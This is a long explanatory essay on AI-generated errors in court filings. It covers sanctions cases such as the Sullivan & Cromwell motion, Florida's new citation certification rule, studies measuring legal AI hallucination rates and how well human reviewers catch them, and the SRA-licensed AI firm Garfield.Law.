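The firm's precautions were thorough on paper. It gave lawyers access to generative AI only after they had completed two training modules, and it tracked completion. The training included repeated warnings about invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and an instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required lawyers to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently, and failing to do so was itself a breach of policy.

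Dietderich admitted that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. He wrote that the ordinary citation review "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI", or the manual errors. This could mean that someone checked the citations and missed the problems, or that nobody did the review properly. Dietderich did not say in the letter which happened, though it matters for deciding who was at fault. He named no one else and took responsibility as the signer. Legal Cheek reported that the firm had not disclosed whether it had disciplined anyone.

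The tracking system could show that a lawyer had taken the course, but not that she had checked a particular brief. The letter doesn't describe any rule that the motion could not be filed until someone recorded having opened each cited case. Dietderich said the firm was considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

Joe Patrice, writing in Above the Law, wants a junior lawyer to print every case and check the brief line by line, and a more senior lawyer to then repeat the whole process. He suspects that reviewers edit less heavily once AI has done the early work, though he concedes that nobody knows how much of this motion AI produced. His method would be expensive for clients, but it would have caught most of the errors listed in the schedule, whether a machine or a person made them.

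Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) recalls a proposed class action against Amazon earlier in the year, in which a lawyer at another firm used generative AI and Boies Schiller, as co-counsel, failed to catch the false material. Boies Schiller did catch the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, where it was opposing counsel. These are only two cases, but the difference makes sense because lawyers read an opponent's brief looking for mistakes. A court cannot count on this check when it hears only one side, as the liquidators had asked it to do.

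### What Judge Glenn did

Judge Glenn held a hearing on 22 April and granted the corrected motion the next day. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* discusses the objections at length and lets the liquidators issue subpoenas. It calls the motion "corrected" but does not mention AI, the errors or sanctions. *Case Roundup for July 13, 2026* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings in June. Law360's running list of its coverage, *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026), has no item about sanctions up to 22 June.

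The judge may have thought the letter was enough, or he may have dealt with the matter in court. Boies Schiller would have struggled to obtain sanctions by asking for them, because the bankruptcy courts' version of Rule 11 has the same 21-day grace period and Sullivan & Cromwell corrected the motion nine days after filing it. The judge could still have imposed sanctions on his own initiative.

The clients do not seem to have suffered much. Above the Law reports that the errors delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks, but they had already waited three months before coming to New York. Their lawyers told the judge they had needed regulatory licences, which arrived only in the week of the hearing.

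### Whom courts punish when a firm has rules

American judges have disagreed about whether to punish the lawyer or the firm since long before AI. In 1989, the Supreme Court limited sanctions to the individual signer in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*. It reasoned that a signer cannot leave it to a trusted colleague to make sure a paper is sound, and that penalizing the firm as well would blur the message that checking is the signer's own job. The drafters of Rule 11 reversed the result in 1993. They relied on the ordinary principle that an employer answers for work its employees do on its behalf, and noted that a firm would normally have had three weeks to fix the paper.

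Judge Castel followed the newer approach in *Mata*. He penalized both the lawyers and their firm, as SDNY Blog's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* describes. Two rulings from 2025 then reached opposite results.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July, Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama punished three Butler Snow lawyers but not the firm. They were defending a former head of the state's prisons against a suit by a prisoner who had been stabbed. One of them, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for authorities to support two motions and added the results without checking them. Five citations were false. Neither the lawyer who had drafted the motions nor the head of the practice group, whose name was on them, checked what Reeves had added.

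Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them give her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other pending cases. She did not think a fine would be enough, because courts had already fined and embarrassed many lawyers and the problem had continued.

The judge did not punish Butler Snow because she thought the firm had acted reasonably. It had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use for research, and Reeves admitted that he had broken the policy. After the errors came to light, the firm hired outside lawyers to check its other cases for more.

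The ruling is weaker support for firms with good policies than it first appears. Both motions concerned discovery, when the parties obtain evidence from each other, and Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. Manasco relied instead on the court's inherent power, which generally requires bad faith or something close to it. A firm that had tried to prevent the misconduct was unlikely to meet that standard. Under Rule 11, the firm would have had to show exceptional circumstances to avoid being held responsible, and a policy that somebody ignored probably would not qualify.

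In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided two months earlier in Los Angeles, two law firms paid and no individual did. Lawyers from Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Jackie Lacey, a former Los Angeles district attorney, in a suit against her insurer. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling a dispute over evidence as special master, someone a judge appoints to handle part of a case. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, where colleagues who did not know AI had been used worked it into a brief.

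Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner looked up the authorities because they interested him, and he could not find two of them. When he asked about those two, K&L Gates sent a new version without them, but it still contained other false material.

He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 towards State Farm's costs, threw out the brief and refused the order that Lacey's side wanted. He thought the lawyers' conduct, taken together, came close to bad faith. But he accepted their apologies as sincere and thought it would not be just to punish the individuals further.

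The results differed partly because the failures were different. Reeves bypassed his firm's rules, while the error in *Lacey* went uncaught in a handover between two firms, each of which seems to have assumed that the other had done the checking. The penalties also had different aims. Manasco wanted to deter lawyers, and Wilner mainly wanted to compensate an opponent for the time and money spent on a bad brief.

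More recent rulings have mostly punished individuals. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a 2026 decision by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware, who found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with false authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who works with lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it, and the judge did not sanction him.

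The Delaware decision keeps the signature rule but reduces the punishment for a lawyer who had little chance to check the filing. That seems humane, though it may encourage out-of-town lawyers to send their drafts late. A lawyer who receives a brief ten minutes before the deadline can still refuse to sign it, though refusing would harm the client somewhat.

In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal took a stricter view in *Reddy v. Saroya*. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a contractor had drafted the document with the hallucinated citations, but the court held that the lawyer bore "ultimate responsibility". The lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm, but on that approach an unenforced ban protects the person who issued it no better than having no rule.

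### Personal sanctions or sanctions on the firm

The case for punishing the individual is that the signer can always check. She needs no permission to open a legal database, and if she has no time she can decline to sign. A reprimand or a referral to the bar also stays on her record when she changes jobs. A fine the size of the one in *Lacey* would mean little to Sullivan & Cromwell, where Legal Cheek puts the average annual profit per equity partner at about £5 million.

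But the firm sets the conditions the signer works under. It chooses the AI tools, decides how many people work on a motion and accepts the client's deadline. It can also require junior lawyers to submit a copy of every cited case with the draft, a rule that one associate could not easily impose on her colleagues. The Prince motion was an emergency, and Judge Glenn's opinion lists five Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers as counsel. The letter does not give haste or staffing as a cause, so whether either contributed is unknown. A judge who looks only at who signed the motion has no reason to ask whether the firm's deadline or staffing contributed.

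Firms are also more reliable at paying than individual lawyers. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. They had tried to collect from him directly, and the judge found he had given them the "runaround". The judge had also imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can hurt a client who never saw the brief.

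The objection to sanctioning firms is that even a careful firm cannot watch every lawyer, and if it is sanctioned regardless of its precautions, it has less reason to take them. A judge could take those precautions into account by asking what the firm did to find out whether its lawyers obeyed its policies, for instance by checking the citations in a few briefs each month. Sparing any firm with a good policy would reward firms for what they put in writing, and Sullivan & Cromwell's review failed even though its written policies were excellent.

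A sensible division would make the firm repay the opponent's costs in almost every case and reserve reprimands for individuals who had a real chance to catch the error. The firm could avoid a further penalty by showing that it had tested its own rules. Rule 11 already allows most of this. The division would make little difference to solo and very small practices, which Pfefferkorn found account for most of the American cases, because the lawyer and the firm are often the same person.

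### Making the signer certify

Courts have also tried to prevent errors by adding certification requirements. In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began making lawyers certify that either they had not used generative AI or a person had checked its output against traditional sources. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule later that year, then dropped it in 2024. Other judges adopted their own versions, which lawyers had to keep track of.

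Florida has replaced its patchwork with a single rule. The Supreme Court of Florida adopted it on 28 May 2026 in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case SC2026-0673. Anyone who signs a court filing now represents, in addition to what a signature already certified, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

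The same day, the chief justice barred lower courts from setting their own requirements for AI disclosures or certificates. *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (Chase, 2026) withdrew one such local order four days later.

Filers in Florida therefore do not have to tell the court whether they used AI. Judges lose a possible warning, but not a very reliable one, since the two supervisors in *Cork* could truthfully have said that they had used no AI. To promise that the insolvency rule existed, they would have had to look it up or risk being wrong.

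The new promise about authorities is also stricter than the one next to it. A signer vouches that a document has "good grounds" only to the best of her knowledge, information and belief. The promise about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly believes a fake case is real has apparently still broken it. Judges "may" impose sanctions but do not have to, so they can consider how careful she was.

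How much the promise covers depends on what "accurately cited" means. The Prince filings contain useful examples.

| Error | Example | Does the Florida promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An authority does not exist | The nonexistent case that Boies Schiller reported | Yes |
| The reference is wrong | *Soundview* in volume 503 instead of 543 | Yes |
| The quotation is invented | "On an ex parte basis", attributed to section 1519(b) | Probably |
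| A real authority does not support the point | A declaration that confused section 1517(d) with Rule 6004(h) on a 14-day delay | Unclear |
| A good argument or an unfavourable case is missing | No known example | No |

A lawyer could check the first two rows with a search and the third by opening the source. For the fourth, she has to read and understand the authority, and two competent lawyers may disagree about whether it supports a claim. The older promise of good grounds may cover the worst misdescriptions. The new wording doesn't cover omissions, although conduct rules separately require American lawyers to disclose binding authority that goes directly against their client. A lawyer could satisfy the certificate in full and still lose a case that a better argument would have won.

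There is little evidence that certificates reduce errors. The Florida court offered none, and gave uniformity as its main reason for the change. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers were already subject to a signature rule, a local rule on the accuracy of filings, and a firm policy that required more than Florida does, but they still filed the motion. Nobody counts the lawyers who check a case because they have to sign a certificate, though, so any errors prevented this way would go unrecorded. Certificates may be most useful to people representing themselves, who are less likely to know that a chatbot can invent a case.

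Florida's rule is too new to judge by results, so the abandoned local orders would make a better test. Before June, some Florida circuits required certificates and others did not. A researcher could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each group of circuits and compare the error rates.

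## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed the errors in one motion, but that doesn't show how often such reviews fail. The failure rate depends on how many mistakes the software makes and what share of them a reviewer catches. Researchers have measured the software's mistakes many times, though often on products that have since changed. Hardly any studies have measured what share of the mistakes reviewers catch.

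### How often legal AI is wrong

The best-known figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three research products between March and May of that year. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that produced bad answers. All three products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" at the time.

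The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They counted it as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no sources for its claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
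| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column partly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's product gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which created more chances for error.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's product got the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* backwards. Its output also described Nebraska's highest court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by somebody else. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed all three.

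LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution in applying these figures to the products on sale in 2026. But it also describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court in April 2026 found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the current versions.

More recent tests mostly cover general-purpose models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They looked only for cases that did not exist or whose names did not match their references. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed these checks. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest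 model they tested, from late 2025.

Those rates are per citation, and a brief contains many citations. If errors were spread randomly, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of at least one bad citation at the lower rate and 74% at the higher rate. Errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, so the real chances would be somewhat lower. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

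Access to a search tool can reduce invented citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law. Without a search tool, GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. When the models had a search tool, the rate depended on whether they used it.

Even these figures depend on the database used for checking. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) points out that a genuine citation looks invented if the database does not contain it. A search for missing cases can therefore expose fabrications when the database is thorough, but it cannot measure an AI system's other errors.

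### Trials with law students

Several teams have run randomised trials of legal work done with AI, nearly always with law students. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

A larger trial of newer tools had better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a product that retrieves legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as emailing a client, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, with two tasks done using each tool and two without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The researchers singled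 out Vincent for not introducing more hallucinations.

This is encouraging for firms, but the results cover only finished work, so an error-free memo could mean that the student caught the tool's error or that the tool never made one.

A trial that Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published in April 2026 comes a little closer to testing review. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 students wrote a legal memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The good students had apparently accepted changes they should have rejected. Some of this may be chance, since people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. Everyone revised with AI, so there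 was no group revising by hand for comparison.

The experiment most like real review involved debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's own check is usually the only one. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, and the files average 55 pages.

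*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that checks each file against seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the relevant passages in the original documents. The researchers trained 66 law students and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

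Students with the assistant judged roughly 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases they followed bad advice on a point that students working alone had got right.

The benefit also varied by type of error. When a creditor asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students with the assistant noticed 17 of 18 times, and the others noticed 11 times. The assistant made no real difference with defects in the debtor's address, where students caught 12 of 19 with it and 13 without it. Both groups missed half of the six defects in the debt's chain of ownership.

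The design may have favoured the assistant slightly. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied, so a slow student could appear to have approved a defect she never looked at. But the students working alone had a checklist and more time than court staff, and they seem to have been stricter than the court. In one sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. An AI assistant that occasionally misleads its users could still improve on four minutes of unaided reading.

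### Planted errors

Worledge and colleagues could count missed errors because three research assistants had already reviewed each file. A simpler method is to plant errors and see who finds them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI errors and practising lawyers or judges, so the share of errors they would catch is unknown.

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including invented cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. They used the collection to test software, but a researcher could give the same excerpts to lawyers to see whether they catch the errors.

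For now, the closest evidence comes from medicine. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI.

Of the mistakes clinicians made with AI, 45.5% came from trusting it too much. This is not the share of the AI's wrong answers that clinicians accepted, or how often clinicians were wrong overall. It also leaves out the mistakes that the AI helped them avoid.

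The figure for clinicians is a poor guide to how lawyers would perform, because a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists, while a clinician cannot look up the right answer for a scan. A lawyer who checks should easily do better at catching fabricated authorities than the clinicians did at catching errors. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument is more like reading a scan, because it takes judgement and the reviewer has already seen a confident answer. The tendency to defer to the machine probably carries over to that kind of review, though nobody has shown how strongly.

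The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they already viewed AI favourably. The task was not legal work, but the finding about effort seems very relevant to law, where approving a draft can take seconds and correcting it can take an afternoon.

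### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers get less practice at finding errors as the software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of AI summaries of medical records. At that rate, a reviewer would check about 68 summaries for each one with a hallucination. After a few days of finding nothing, she might reasonably start to skim. But 10,000 summaries would still include about 147 with hallucinations.

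The errors also look like correct work. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that the proofreading skills lawyers have developed over their careers are poorly suited to AI's mistakes. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking a research product whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might sound reasonable and cite a real case, but when she reads the case, it does not support the answer.

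A confident tone does little to distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles, but their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7% on recent changes to legislation. Restrepo and colleagues also expect, based on their simplified model, that fabrication is most likely on unsettled questions with little precedent. If they are right, the tool is least reliable when the lawyer is also least sure of the answer.

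Product design can make checking even harder. Magesh and colleagues often found that Westlaw's product gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that a filter removed references to bad law after the model had written the answer. This left the user with a false statement and no link that might have exposed it.

Thorough checking takes a lot of time. The research assistants in Los Angeles needed 14.1 minutes per file, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys take. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Checking them at two minutes each would take over 33 hours and would confirm only that the cases exist and the quotations are right.

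*From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the tool never found. A reviewer can catch a misquotation by checking the source, but she can find a missing precedent only by doing the research again. A firm that repeated the research every time would lose much of the time the tool saved, but otherwise it would be relying on the tool to have found everything important.

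### One reader and two

Suppose a firm uses AI to produce 1,000 documents, and 50 of them contain a serious error. A reader who catches 80% of the errors finds 40 and misses ten. A second reader who works independently and also catches 80% finds eight of those ten, leaving two (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second reader instead trusts the first and approves everything, the firm pays for a second review and all ten errors remain.

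Even a conscientious second reader may do worse than this calculation suggests, because the ten remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to catch. If 40 of the 50 errors were invented cases that anyone could look up, and the other ten were missing precedents that neither reader would think of, each reader would catch 80% of the errors on their own, but the second would find nothing the first had missed. She would need to do something different from the first reader, such as researching the question from scratch.

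The two supervisors in *Cork v Smith* largely trusted the people who had handled the letter before them. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026), by an employee of a legal software company, describes another English case, from April 2026, in which a paralegal used AI for research on a small claim. A consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents it covered, and a director of the firm filed a written argument that she claimed not to have reviewed. The argument cited real cases, but with wrong references and for points they did not support. Opposing lawyers found the errors, and Judge Grimshaw referred two solicitors to the SRA.

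Opponents also miss errors, though they are about as independent as a reader can be. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, an American appeals court found that roughly half the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. *Flow-by-Flow* mentions a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented authorities nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later set aside.

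Better AI can reduce the number of errors that reach clients even if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents contain errors and a reader catches 40 of them, so ten get through. If better AI reduces the 50 to five and the reader then catches only 40% of them, three get through. Even if she caught none, only five would. Clients are better off with the better AI, but the reader now catches two faulty documents instead of 40. She is still responsible for all 1,000, although her review has much less effect on whether they are right.

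### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest remedy is a warning, but the evidence for it is not encouraging. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, researchers warned people about AI's accuracy. On maths problems, the warning had no significant effect on how often participants checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Lawyers under pressure may well behave the same way, as the solicitor in *Cork* did despite seeing repeated warnings.

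People may check AI output more often after encountering an error in it. A study that tested AI on Indian law also surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and careful students may be more likely to notice fabrications in the first place. A law school could test the idea by having some students catch a planted fake case early in their training, then comparing how often they and other students check later.

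Showing reviewers the source is more promising. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant around quotations from the file because earlier studies had found that people rely less on bad advice when they can check the evidence for it. Explanations of why the AI reached its answer can instead make people more likely to accept a mistake. The Los Angeles trial is consistent with quotations helping reviewers but doesn't prove it, since no group received the recommendations without them.

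Worledge and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students. Students who received legal complaints with AI highlighting finished about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where they might notice something the software did not mark. It is less useful when the problem is in a document the software never retrieved.

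Software can also do some of the checking. In the test with planted errors, Liu and colleagues gave AI models access to legal databases and let them investigate each citation. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 62.8%, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. A lawyer with ten citations to check might prefer GPT-5's longer list, but a court clerk with hundreds of briefs would probably find that many false alarms unmanageable.

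Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup there could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. Most of the AI checkers found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, but even GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The software also found more than ten human mistakes in the original briefs, so it can help even with careful work.

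The same calculation applies to a software checker as to a human second reader. A checker that runs on the same AI model as the drafting program may make the same mistakes, and in Bauer's model of AI liability, this overlap makes failures harder to establish. Using a different AI model or a plain database search should make the second check more independent, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

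A law firm could test its reviewers itself by planting known errors in drafts before review, counting how many the reviewers mark, and removing any they missed before the drafts leave the office. Fifty planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 40%.

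## Garfield.Law and LawFairy: law firms licensed to deliver work by software

Testing reviewers with planted errors would be most useful at a firm that sends out more documents than its lawyers can read. Software does most of the work at two firms the SRA has licensed, so they could reach that volume. In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to recover small debts. In February 2026 it authorised LawFairy, whose software applies fixed rules to immigration questions.

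### What the SRA approved in 2025

Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because suing cost too much. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield.Law works. The customer uploads the unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. The software checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether the debtor looks solvent, then offers a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, the software assesses their reasons and drafts a response. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the software can issue a claim, apply for a default judgment, respond to a defence and prepare the papers for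 trial.

The authorisation took eight months. In its announcement, the SRA listed the safeguards it was relying on:

- The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it.
- It takes a step only when the client has approved that step.
- The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase.
- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance.
- Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

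The last two apply to every law firm the SRA regulates. The SRA also asked how the firm would check quality, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest.

The ban on proposing case law addresses made-up cases, the error that has embarrassed the most lawyers. It is a minor limitation in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, which usually depends on facts. But the program in *Cork v Smith* produced a made-up paragraph of legislation, which such a ban would not have stopped. Garfield relies on its design to prevent that kind of error. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a conventional rule-based program has overall control and that this greatly reduces hallucinations in the part that uses a language model. He treats most of the details as a trade secret, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, so outsiders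 have to rely on his account of how well this works.

### The client as a checker

Client approval means a person checks the software's work, but that person may not be a lawyer. A plumber, for example, knows whether he finished the job, what he charged and whether the customer complained, which a solicitor reading the letter would not. But he is a poor judge of whether the software has calculated the limitation period correctly or left out something the court will need.

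For a Channel 4 documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor compared the documents without knowing who had drafted which, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. She preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI because of the price. The test involved only one claim and one assessor, but a client is unlikely to notice missing information.

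Client approval also does not protect the person who receives the letter. Young says that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or another resolution without a court case, and that defendants contest only about 2% to 5% of cases. A judge or an opposing lawyer will therefore rarely examine the documents closely, and a debtor who pays an inflated demand may never find out that it was wrong. Young argues that debtors benefit from receiving properly presented claims, and he may be right if the alternative is a letter that an angry creditor wrote alone.

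### Who reads the documents

When the firm launched, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output. The Gazette remarked that this would not be viable if the system became popular. Young told Legal IT Insider that he would move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". In Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025), he described software sifting documents first and humans looking only at those that raised a problem or a question.

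He does not seem to have made the switch yet. In the autumn of 2025 he said that a qualified solicitor still checked each document before it went out. He said that if Garfield produced more than he could read, he would recruit more solicitors and add automated checks as an extra layer. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer checks the documents that language models create. That might be slightly narrower than a promise to check every document, since the rule-based part of the system could produce some without a language model.

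Young added that lawyers now rarely change anything, so the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". A tired reviewer can spoil a correct document, but rare corrections may also mean that the reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. Garfield could test for this by planting errors.

Reading everything is still feasible at the firm's current size. Garfield says clients have started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or around 11 a week. Its low prices will make reading everything harder as it grows. The trainee in the television test billed £225 an hour before tax, and at that rate £7.50 buys two minutes of reading. A lawyer's time costs the firm less than the client pays for it, but the reading would still leave little of the fee for anything else.

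### The trial in Wandsworth

Garfield's first trial took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, was suing a hospitality business over unpaid fees. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and brought a counterclaim. After a three-hour hearing, the court awarded her £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.

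The judgment is unreported, so we know about the software's part mainly from Garfield, whose account appears in Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm*. The software generated the letter before claim, prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, helped with a procedural questionnaire, drafted four witness statements and put together the trial bundle. Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, to present the case. Li said afterwards that the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and that advocacy remained "a fundamentally human exercise".

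Taquidir paid Garfield about £400. The published accounts do not give the barrister's fee or say whether the £400 covered it, so the total cost of winning is unclear.

Young claimed this was the first trial an AI lawyer had ever won against human opposition, which is an overstatement because a human barrister argued the case. Legal Cheek's *Robot triumphs at Wandsworth CC* reported that no lawyer had handled the pre-trial work. That is hard to reconcile with Young's statement a month earlier that a lawyer checks whatever the language models draft. The firm claims to have recovered or resolved about £500,000 for its clients.

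Li, who had every reason to read the drafts closely, thought they were "more than sufficient" for this trial. But a dispute about an oral agreement depends heavily on which witnesses the judge believes. Winning it shows that the software can produce usable papers for a contested case, though it is very little evidence of how many of the firm's other documents contain mistakes.

### What a clean sample proves

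A firm that stops reading every document can still estimate its error rate by checking a random sample. Suppose a solicitor checks 300 documents picked at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the firm's documents were faulty, each pick would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 were sound would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of documents checked gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

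That is a decent result for an afternoon or two of reading, but it only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the firm sends out 10,000 documents a year, up to about 100 of them could be faulty, and the sample doesn't show which ones. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also depends on the checker catching every error. If she catches only some, the firm has to divide the limit by the share she catches. And it depends on the system staying the same, because the firm can learn little about this month's version from documents last month's version produced.

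| What the firm checked, finding no errors | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 documents, checker catches every error | 1.0% |
| 300 documents, checker catches 80% of errors | 1.2% |
| 300 documents, checker catches 40% of errors | 2.5% |
| 300 documents, but the AI model changed after the first 250 | 5.8% for the new model |
| 3,000 documents, checker catches every error | 0.1% |

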